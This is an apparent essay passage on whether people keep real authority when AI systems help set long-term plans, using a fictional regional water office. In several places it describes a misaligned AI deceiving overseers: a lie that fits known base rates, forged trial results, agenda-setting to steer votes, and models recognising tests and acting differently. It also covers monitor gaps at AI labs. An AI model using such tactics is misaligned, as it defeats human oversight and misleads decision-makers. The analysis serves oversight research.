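At a bias of b = 0.30, the AI would send the same message whatever the truth was, so the officials learn nothing from it. They should still keep the decision, because guessing 0.5 does slightly better than letting the AI decide and always build far too much. The two options do equally well at a bias of about 0.29.

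### When giving up the decision pays

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better by delegating to an informed agent than by asking the agent for advice, as long as the conflict between them isn't too large relative to her own uncertainty. Long-range planning with an AI greatly increases that uncertainty, which strengthens the case for delegation.

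Dessein also considered letting the agent decide while the principal keeps a veto, which resembles the human sign-off that many people want for AI plans. He found that keeping the veto usually lowers the principal's expected result unless their interests conflict to an extreme degree. To avoid a veto, the agent has to propose something the principal would accept, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows.

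Judged on results alone, the case for people to keep the decision therefore gets weaker as an AI's goals get closer to theirs. A region's people may still want to keep it because they value governing themselves, even if they end up with a slightly worse reservoir. The models leave out any such value.

The results also depend on the agent already having the relevant knowledge. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert first chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he learns only what serves his own interests. If he has to advise someone who will discount self-serving information, he may have reason to learn what is useful to both of them. An AI that has to persuade the farmers' representatives might investigate how the farms would fare, which an AI with full control of the water plan might never do. The officials could then do better by keeping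 the decision, even though the AI's advice would not convey everything it knows.

An AI with authority may also face different decisions than the officials would have. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls this a difference in reach. A capable AI with slightly wrong goals might negotiate a water-sharing treaty that the officials could never have arranged, and the region could gain despite the misalignment. But an AI whose judgment the officials fully trust could take on riskier projects than they would have attempted. Comparing how the AI and the officials manage the same reservoir would miss both effects.

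### A bias that nobody can observe

To use the table, the officials need to know b, and they can't infer it from the AI's advice. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI that has consistent preferences but may misinterpret which options are available. Different rankings can then produce the same recommendations. In one example with three options, the recommendations show that the AI ranks x above y, but not where it ranks z. So all of an AI's advice may suit the officials even though its goals differ from theirs. They could infer the whole ranking if the AI treated one set of options as part of another exactly when it was, but they can't see its interpretations either.

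Tests on real systems have the same weakness. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

If the officials cannot measure b, they might prepare for its worst possible value. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who knows only that the agent's bias is upward and no larger than some limit. Her best rule against the worst case is the one she would use if the bias were exactly at the limit, and it also protects her against every smaller bias. But she needs to know the limit and the direction, and nobody knows either for a highly capable AI. Preparing for the worst can also increase the officials' losses. If they prepare for b = 0.30, they will keep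 the decision and ignore the AI's advice. If b is really 0.05, their average loss will be about 33 times as large as if they had let the AI decide.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, look for protection that doesn't require knowing the AI's goals. They consider a doctor who knows that 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment. The AI can see a trait that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and no one in the larger group does. An aligned AI would report this. A misaligned one could claim that no one in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the lie fits everything the doctor knows. The doctor would then treat everyone in the larger group, who don't need it, and leave the smaller group untreated.

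Their remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can influence. Suppose the water officials know from inspections that a quarter of the region's pipes need replacing. They give the AI only a feature that separates one percent of the pipes from the rest. To get the other 99 percent replaced, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them were faulty, which the inspections contradict. It can therefore mislead the officials about at most one percent of the pipes. Wider access would increase both the benefit from an honest AI and the risk from a dishonest one.

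The protection is weaker when about half the pipes need replacing, because the AI could then persuade the officials to replace either the one percent or the 99 percent. It also relies on good records of the overall rate, which they may have for pipes but don't have for fifty-year plans.

### Winning approval with true evidence

Forcing the AI to be honest would not return full control to the officials. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an adviser who starts with no more knowledge than the person he advises and must report whatever an investigation finds. He controls only which investigation takes place.

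"Bayesian Persuasion" describes a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With perfect evidence, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

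The same could happen with 100 proposals from the AI, of which 30 are good. The AI picks a trial that passes all 30 good proposals and 30 of the 70 bad ones. When a proposal passes, the officials correctly conclude that it has an even chance of being good, which is just enough for them to approve it. They approve 60 proposals and reject 40. They are right about the 30 good ones they approve and the 40 bad ones they reject, which makes 70 right decisions, the same number as if they had rejected everything without a trial. The trial gets the AI twice as many approvals as perfect evidence would, but the officials are right no more often.

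The officials can defend themselves by committing to a stricter standard. If they approve only proposals that are at least 90 percent likely to be good, the AI's best trial passes the 30 good ones and only about three bad ones, and the officials decide correctly about 97 times out of 100. But to keep this commitment, they have to reject a proposal that is 80 percent likely to be good, which will look foolish at the time. Alternatively, they could design the trial themselves, if they know enough.

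*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* ranks three kinds of communication from least to most trustworthy: cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. The officials' 30 mistaken approvals are a reason to be careful with this ranking, because evidence that people can trust to be true may still have been chosen to get them to say yes. Closer agreement on goals does not necessarily help either. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that it can lead the adviser to reveal less, although Crawford and Sobel found that with cheap talk it leads the adviser to reveal more.

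An AI that runs its own simulations may also be able to falsify the results. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender who can sometimes replace an official report with a message of his choice, without the reader being able to tell. In the example of the 100 proposals, if the chance of a replacement is no more than three in seven, or about 43 percent, the AI can still win 60 approvals by choosing a more accurate trial to make up for the forged passes. If the chance is any higher, a pass is too unreliable and the officials approve nothing, so the region loses the 30 good proposals as well. Tamper-proof records would therefore get good proposals approved when the chance is above three in seven, but at or below that level they would leave the AI just as able to win approval for bad ones.

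The model also assumes that both sides share a complete list of the possible states of the world and agree on how likely each one is. A participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion of persuasive AI on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone could define such a list in most real cases. If the AI's list is longer than the officials', it can choose trials that leave out something they haven't thought of, such as the village cemetery.

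### When goals change and advisers multiply

All three models treat the goals of both sides as fixed, which leaves out two possibilities that help the human side. Developers can train an AI to bring its goals closer to people's, much as Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal might recruit and train subordinates who share her aims. An AI that is uncertain what people want may also have a reason to ask them, which an adviser with settled goals lacks.

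But the bias b also shrinks when the officials' goals move towards the AI's. Suppose the AI wants a reservoir that is 0.30 too large, and after ten years of its briefings the officials want one 0.25 larger than they did before. The bias is now 0.05, so letting the AI decide is the better option in the table, even though the AI hasn't changed. In the model, this counts as closer agreement, although the AI helped to shape the goals by which the officials judge it.

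The officials can also use more than one adviser. If one AI wants a larger reservoir than they do and another wants a smaller one, each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. Debate between AIs is meant to work this way. Ten copies of the same AI would help much less, because they would probably share the same bias. And if the officials divide the plan among ten AIs, they will have less attention for each part, so E falls and each AI gains real authority.

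## The difference between joint authorship and nominal sign-off

In joint authorship, the content of a decision depends on the reasons and values of the people who share in making it. At the other extreme is nominal sign-off, an approval that the rules require but that people would give whatever the proposal contained. The economic models measure control by results, meaning whose favourite plan goes ahead and how far it is from what the other side wanted. By that measure, officials who worked out the size of a reservoir with the AI are no better off than officials who happened to like the size it picked, even though only the first group took part in setting the goal, as joint authors.

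Much real approval falls between joint authorship and nominal sign-off. For example, an official might refuse to drain the river but sign any of a hundred other plans. Her veto protects the region from one disaster, but she contributes none of the content of the plan she signs.

### Acting together

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman described what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives a fuller set of conditions, using the example of two people who travel to Boston together. Each intends that they make the trip, and that it come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk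 of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way. Each will stick to the intention as long as the other does, other things equal. All of this is largely out in the open, so each has evidence of what the other intends.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, so people who fail to meet one of them may still be acting together. He doesn't require equal knowledge, and the travellers may have different reasons for going. He also allows that different psychological mechanisms might fill the role his conditions describe, so we can ask whether an AI fills that role before settling whether it has intentions.

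In the water office, the first problem is with the requirement that detailed plans fit together. Bratman points out that people's plans are usually partial. A traveller can decide now to visit Boston and work out later how to get from the airport to her sister's house. The officials can leave details open too, but for years four to fifty their only plan may be to do what the AI proposes, and any proposal would fit that plan.

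Openness is also hard because current tests cannot reliably reveal an AI's goals. And the two sides may not depend on each other equally. After ten years, the officials might be unable to run the water system without the AI, while the AI could run it without them. They would then keep to the plan because they could not leave it.

Meeting all of Bratman's conditions still wouldn't make the officials joint authors. The conditions concern how people carry out an activity together, so one of the travellers may have chosen the destination, the date and the hotel. Bratman also raises the hard case of a person who joins a shared activity because the other has seriously deceived him. He uses it to question whether the partners owe each other anything, and leaves open that they share an intention.

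### Tracking and tracing

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a more demanding idea, meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 and that it still has no generally accepted definition. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Having a person in the process isn't enough, since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on.

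Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI trained on approval could be just as unreliable, serving the officials' values in the plans they can check and ignoring them in its plans for year thirty.

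An AI can track the officials' reasons even if they don't understand its plan, so a perfectly faithful AI would satisfy that part of the condition however far ahead it could see. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, which brings back the evaluation gap. They also leave open whose reasons count, so an AI that tracked the reasons of its developers or of the national legislature could be under meaningful human control even if the water officials had no influence on it.

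The tracing condition requires that at least one person among those who design, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the water office, the AI's developers might know that its groundwater forecasts become unreliable after ten years but think they have no responsibility for the region's wells. The officials would be responsible for the wells but not know about this weakness.

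Tracking works best for reasons that people already have. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, a philosophical paper on art and writing made with AI, argues that a creator's reasons often take shape during the work. Cao therefore also requires that the creator's reasons be able to change and that she reflect on the changes instead of passively absorbing them. Her new reasons must then alter the work that follows, and she must be able to reject the system's direction and start one that it did not offer. Picking a favourite from a set of finished outputs does not meet this standard. Officials whose taste for large reservoirs has grown over ten years of AI briefings have a better claim to that preference as their own if they have examined the change and can defend it.

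### What a patient agrees to

Doctors have always had to make decisions with patients who know much less than they do. Informed consent generally requires that the patient is capable of deciding, has received the relevant information, understands it and gives permission without coercion.

The information condition is the most instructive. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not told her about a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The court ruled that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Doctors supply the knowledge of the risks, but the patient's concerns determine which ones they must disclose.

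An AI could follow the same rule only if it knew which of the plan's side effects the officials would consider significant. Understanding is easier, at least in part. The officials can understand that the upper valley would lose its small farms by year twenty, just as a patient can understand that she might lose the use of her hand. But they can't tell whether the forecast is true or what the AI has left out.

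Consent also requires less than joint authorship. A patient's consent makes an operation permissible even if the surgeon devised the whole procedure. The patient also accepts risks mostly to her own body, while the officials accept them on behalf of farmers and people who aren't yet born.

### Four tests for the water plan

The officials could test whether their values affect the plan by giving two separate copies of the AI different briefs, one that puts a flowing river ahead of cheap water and one that reverses the order. The same plan might be best under both. But if the plan for years four to fifty never changes, whatever they write, their values have no effect on it. A change in the expected direction is evidence of influence, though an AI that recognised the test could produce one for show. A seeded-flaw test, which plants known defects in proposals to see whether reviewers catch them,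 checks the reverse, whether people's approval responds to the plan.

One test of joint authorship is whether the officials can add options as well as choose among them. Suppose a farmer suggests pumping surplus river water into the ground each winter and drawing on it in summer. The AI should develop this option as carefully as its own, and the region's engineers should compare the two for the first three years. If the AI only reports that the farmer's idea scored badly, the officials have gained very little from being allowed to add it.

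Could the officials refuse the AI's plan and live with the result? In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal accepts even a poor project because her alternative is worth nothing. With a good fallback, she could turn it down. The region could maintain a fallback by keeping a conventional ten-year plan up to date and employing engineers who can run the pumps without the AI. This costs money every year, and a budget committee will be tempted to cut it. Once the engineers have gone, refusing the plan may leave the region without water, so the officials' veto is of little use.

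One test is whether the officials can say what they gave up. Before voting, each could write down, without the AI's help, what the region would lose under the plan and who would bear the loss. For year two, an official might write that households will pay more so that the leaks get fixed sooner. For year thirty, she might be able to write only that the AI considered the other plans worse. An official could also give a fluent answer by reciting the AI's summary from memory, so someone affected by the plan, such as a farmer whose land is at stake, should ask follow-up questions.

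The plan could pass all four tests for its first three years. Beyond that, the officials can still compare the results of different briefs and keep a fallback ready, because neither requires them to foresee year thirty. But they need the AI's forecasts to judge a new option or to know what they are giving up. So they can keep some influence over the later years, but with much less understanding of how they are using it.

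### Who draws up the list

Agenda control means influencing a decision by choosing which options people get to consider. Say the officials all rank storing winter water underground first, a large reservoir second and rationing third, while the AI prefers the reservoir. If it presents only the reservoir and rationing, they will choose the reservoir, which is the AI's first choice but their second. This happens even though they compare the two carefully, vote honestly and hear nothing false. They would need to think of underground storage themselves to undo it.

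A complete list doesn't always solve the problem when the officials disagree. Here, three of them rank the same options:

| Official's main concern | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Reservoir | Underground storage | Rationing |
| Farms | Underground storage | Rationing | Reservoir |
| River | Rationing | Reservoir | Underground storage |

Three voters prefer the reservoir to underground storage, underground storage to rationing, and rationing to the reservoir, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. If the AI first puts underground storage against rationing, underground storage wins and then loses to the reservoir. If it first puts the reservoir against underground storage, the reservoir wins and then loses to rationing. Whichever option the AI holds back until the second vote will win, so it can choose the outcome by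 choosing the order.

The officials can protect themselves by agreeing on a voting rule before they see the options and then ranking all the options at once. With these three rankings, any rule that treats voters and options equally would produce a tie. The officials would have to keep talking or draw lots, but they would know they were divided, which the AI's two votes would have hidden.

### Who supplies the details

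People already leave many small decisions to AI. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, analysed 638 real conversations with chatbots from four companies, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their software divides each goal into a desired outcome, such as a day's itinerary for New York, and small, separately checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model then traces each requirement to the remark that introduced it and to earlier remarks that prompted it. If a chatbot's draft leads a user to ask for a shorter introduction, the user created the requirement and the chatbot influenced it indirectly. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the software was more than 90 percent accurate.

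The chatbots did 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and nearly all the work of carrying out the goals. They rarely set the overall aim, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. They created about 33 percent of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38 percent in planning and 47 percent in data analysis.

Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models played both the user and the assistant. When the simulated user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent. The officials can't help being vague about year thirty, so they might set every overall aim of the water plan and still leave the AI to decide on the smallholdings, the hourly meters and the cemetery.

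In a further experiment, ten people planned trips with a chatbot, rated each side's contribution, then looked at the software's analysis and rated again. On a five-point scale, they lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points. Their rating of their own part in shaping the goals changed by an average of 1.0 point, but some raised it and others lowered it, for a net rise of 0.2. This suggests that people have a poor sense of their influence on goals, though it doesn't show that they generally overestimate it. Nine of the ten said that the analysis had shown them something they had missed. One participant agreed with the final result but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

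Ten frequent AI users planning holidays are a small and unrepresentative group, and the numbers on the screen may have influenced their second ratings. Many of the 638 conversations also involved models that are now several generations old. Kim and colleagues caution that their scores don't measure responsibility. The scores show where a requirement came from, but not whether it reflects the person's reasons. A simple count also gives a requirement about a pipe fitting the same weight as one about a cemetery.

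A larger contribution from the AI can strengthen people's authorship. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. If the AI asked the officials whether they cared about the cemetery, it would contribute more to the goals, and the plan would better reflect the officials' values. Molinaro and colleagues propose a lasting record of goals that distinguishes those a person has endorsed from those an AI has only inferred. The officials could use such a record to find the AI's additions and question them before construction starts.

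### Writing a statement together

AI has helped people draft a text that was recognisably their own. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a pair of language models that helps people with opposing views find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many group statements, and the other predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts participants see. They rank these drafts, write criticisms of the winner and rank a revised set. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes.

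Participants endorsed the system's statements more strongly than statements by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements won more approval than the first ones. After the round of criticism, the system tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight.

This procedure does well on all four tests. Different opinions would have produced a different statement, and participants can add a point that the drafts missed. They lose little by rejecting the result, and they can see what they conceded by comparing the final statement with what they first wrote. This is possible because the statement is about their own opinions, which they know better than the AI does. The main weakness is that the AI still supplies the drafts. The 2024 system only prevented exact duplicates and had no special mechanism to make the drafts varied or representative.

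Checking gets much harder in a large group. If the system combines a thousand opinions into one statement, a participant can still say whether she agrees with it, but she can't tell whether it represents the other 999 people or whether the AI invented some of the opinions behind it. Tessler and colleagues regard this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose work its overseers can't fully check.

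One suggestion is to divide the thousand people into 100 tables of ten. Each table writes a statement with the AI's help. The AI then looks for agreement within clusters of ten tables and combines the ten cluster statements. A participant could trace the path from her own opinion to the final text by reading about 30 short texts instead of a thousand, and other participants could check the other paths.

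The seating could still decide whose views are kept. If 100 of the 1,000 participants are smallholders and the organisers put one at each table, each is outnumbered nine to one, and their main concern may drop out of every statement. If they sit together, they fill ten tables and write a whole cluster's statement. Whoever assigns the seats has some control over the agenda. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing in real settings.

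The region could use such a procedure to help a thousand residents write the brief for the water plan. The AI would then have a record of what they care about and how they would settle their disagreements. But residents wouldn't learn from the procedure whether the groundwater will last, and the 2024 system, by design, doesn't address the quality of participants' information.

### Why patients can trust their doctors

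One might object that these standards are too high. Many patients understand little about a proposed operation, ask the doctor what she would do in their place, and follow her advice. The decision to have the operation is still theirs. Choosing whom to trust is itself a use of judgment, so officials who leave year thirty to the AI could likewise remain authors of the plan.

The objection is right that people can share authorship without understanding everything. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys, a process that took 20 years. Patients and advocates joined medical experts in public consultations, and many rounds of feedback produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables. Few of the patients could have designed it, but their objections about fairness helped shape it.

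A patient's trust in her doctor, however, has support that doesn't depend on her own understanding. The doctor trained under other doctors and can lose her licence or be sued. Colleagues who understand her work may notice a mistake, and the patient can ask one of them for a second opinion. Records of earlier patients show how the operation usually turns out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar arrangement in aviation, where a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them fails to do their part and an accident results, that person may be responsible instead of the pilot.

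The officials have no comparable grounds for trusting the later years of the plan. Nobody in the region understands the AI's reasoning well enough to check it, a second AI may share its errors, and there is no track record of fifty-year forecasts to consult. The officials may still decide to trust the AI, but they have much less reason to than a patient has to trust her surgeon.

Some patients do agree to a treatment that has no track record, as when they join the first human trial of a new drug. Because the evidence is missing, they get extra protection. An independent committee reviews the trial, researchers usually begin with low doses, and the volunteers know that the treatment is experimental. They can also leave at any time, though leaving won't undo harm the drug has already done. The officials could get similar protection by starting with the parts of the plan that they can reverse.

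## What people do when they approve AI proposals

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested the common assumption that when an expert works with an AI agent, the agent runs the numbers and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Professionals in the experiment often followed their agent without seeming to notice how much it had influenced them. The water officials would probably also say that they make the important decisions themselves, and they may be wrong for the same reason.

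### Analysts who followed a coin

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate a programme's effects from what would have happened anyway. Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their task was to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

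The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible answers. For example, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could compare farms by either of two standard statistical methods (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Separate coin flips decided which answer the agent would favour for each choice and which final recommendation it would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned side.

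If the agent had no influence, participants would match the coin about half the time. On the four analytical choices, they matched it 86 percent of the time. If participants followed the agent on some choices and ignored it on the rest, they would still agree with it by chance on half of the rest, so 86 percent agreement would mean the agent decided about 72 percent of the choices (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86). Herdagdelen and colleagues also report a 72-point difference between how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative.

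Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that participants who had taken a side before the agent made its case switched 60 percent of the time when it argued for the other side, and 6 percent of the time when it agreed with them.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, by which point participants had an estimate of the programme's benefit and a target to compare it with. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54 percent of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36 percent when it didn't. With only 50 people, that gap could be due to chance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a one-sided p-value of 0.069 in the main analysis, meaning that if the agent had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 7 percent of the time.

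But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from only the sides the coin had picked on the four earlier choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The water officials could have a similar problem if they keep the final vote on a reservoir but let the AI decide whether to count its benefits per household or per euro. They might vote freely and still reach the result that the AI's way of counting made likely.

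### A decision that feels like one's own

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices in writing, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agent had influenced people who claimed the recommendation as their own about as much as those who said the agent played the leading role. Asking the officials whether they made up their own minds would therefore reveal very little.

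The participants didn't necessarily choose badly, since both answers to each question were defensible and an analyst with no strong preference loses little by taking a well-argued suggestion. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they merely went along with it. Either way, the result is worrying for shared goal-setting, because people are supposed to use their own values and experience to settle questions without a single right answer, and in this experiment a coin flip decided most of them.

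The experiment may overstate the effect in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leanings to make the influence of those leanings measurable. The cooperative was fictional, so no farmer would suffer from a poor choice, and the participants had no prior involvement with the problem. Officials who have argued about farm water for ten years would probably hold firmer views. The sample is also small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

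A persuasive human colleague might also have swayed many of these analysts, but different colleagues lean in different directions, so their influence partly cancels out across a profession. If hundreds of water offices consult the same AI, its leanings could push all their plans the same way, and the officials would take their agreement with one another as a sign that they were right.

The agent may also have been useful. Mediafax reports that six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Those 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Since they chose their own group and had less experience on average, the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. Still, an AI could plausibly improve the parts of an analysis that have right answers while also taking over the judgment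 calls.

### Wrong advice and flattering advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It is easiest to measure on questions with known answers. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some received deliberately wrong AI suggestions and became much less likely to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

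When the officials are asked about groundwater in year thirty, the best answer is often that they don't know. If a fluent forecast makes them less willing to say so, they could be worse off than with no forecast, because they would stop looking for plans that work under several possible futures.

AI systems can also mislead people through sycophancy, which means flattering users and supporting what they already think. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether this pushes people further towards their initial views. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more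 sycophantic, before they made their final choice.

The ordinary model was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63 percent more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet after chatting with it, people who had started out leaning in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Even the more sycophantic model did not push people further apart than having no chat did. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82 percent had expected the AI to drive people apart.

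Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its flattery. It could support someone's plan and still mention a consideration she had missed. Consistent with this, the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. On tasks that depended on personal preferences, the researchers had no direct measure of whether people chose better. If a farmer and a river campaigner each talk to the same AI, their choices might become more similar because both have learned something, or because the AI has drawn both of them towards its own view of a reasonable compromise.

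The evidence on persuasion is also mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite several studies in which researchers built AI systems that persuaded people effectively. They also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models did not change attitudes to four highly polarised political issues, though models built to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did. People may resist more on questions where they already have a strong view. If so, the officials would have some protection in a dispute over farms and the river, but much less when the AI recommends a way of weighting rainfall data.

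The AI did something different in each experiment, which explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results. It argued for an assigned side in Anthropic's study, gave false answers in the study by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, and mixed flattery with useful facts in Conlon and Schwardmann's. In all three, it affected people's decisions for better or worse depending on what it told them. People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their decisions had improved, since it rose after both false answers and useful advice.

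### Who sets the direction at AI companies

AI companies already let agents help set some of their direction. Anthropic sees a clear division of labour in the use of Claude Code, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. The experiment with the farm analysts suggests that this division is less secure than it sounds, because the analysts' choices about how to measure a benefit largely determined what they recommended.

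Anthropic also rates its research and engineering work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous AI). At level 4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic says none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. In one project, however, the agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to choose the direction.

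By November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people still set the higher-level research direction, but these are self-reports based on measures the companies chose. METR, an evaluation organisation, carried out an outside assessment of Anthropic that Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive so far, but most of the decisive evidence in it was redacted.

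The 26 percent figure is also weak evidence of how well people understand the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise and approve a level 4 task without understanding it. They quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position could still choose the next research question, but would depend on the agents to explain what work on the last one had shown.

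People also see very little of what the agents do. Figures from OpenAI imply that a person reviewed only 10 to 100 of every million internal coding sessions. Even a prompt review can come too late. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

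### Decisions that people keep

If people can't review everything, they could reserve the most serious decisions for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish a list of decisions that they will never delegate to an agent. The list might include starting a very large training run, deploying a new model and weakening the monitoring of other agents. They also want companies to disclose any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but hasn't specified which ones.

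The water office could draw up a similar list that includes irreversible steps, such as flooding a valley, and leaves out changes to the repair schedule. Officials would know from the list where to focus their limited attention, and it would be clear who is responsible.

But reserving a decision for people gives them only formal authority over it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore ask companies to show that the people who approve these decisions use their own judgment.

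### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

Seeded-flaw tests can help show whether reviewers use their own judgment, and other high-risk fields already rely on them. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether its officers notice them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the test organizers already know, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

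A company can run the test on its automated monitors or on the human reviewers who come after them. Apollo Research has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, found no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

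Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals the AI makes to the water office have a serious flaw. If the officials reject 80 of the flawed proposals and 45 of the sound ones, they approve 875, of which 20 are flawed. Their review has cut the share of flawed proposals from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. If they reject only 20 of the flawed proposals and the same 45 sound ones, they approve 935, of which 80, or about 8.6 percent, are flawed. The region would then get little protection from their review, even though they had turned down 65 proposals and might feel they were being strict.

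The test also has to count the sound proposals that reviewers reject. Officials who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw, but the region would get no water plan. If they reject flawed and sound proposals at the same rate, their approval is no evidence of quality, however many they reject.

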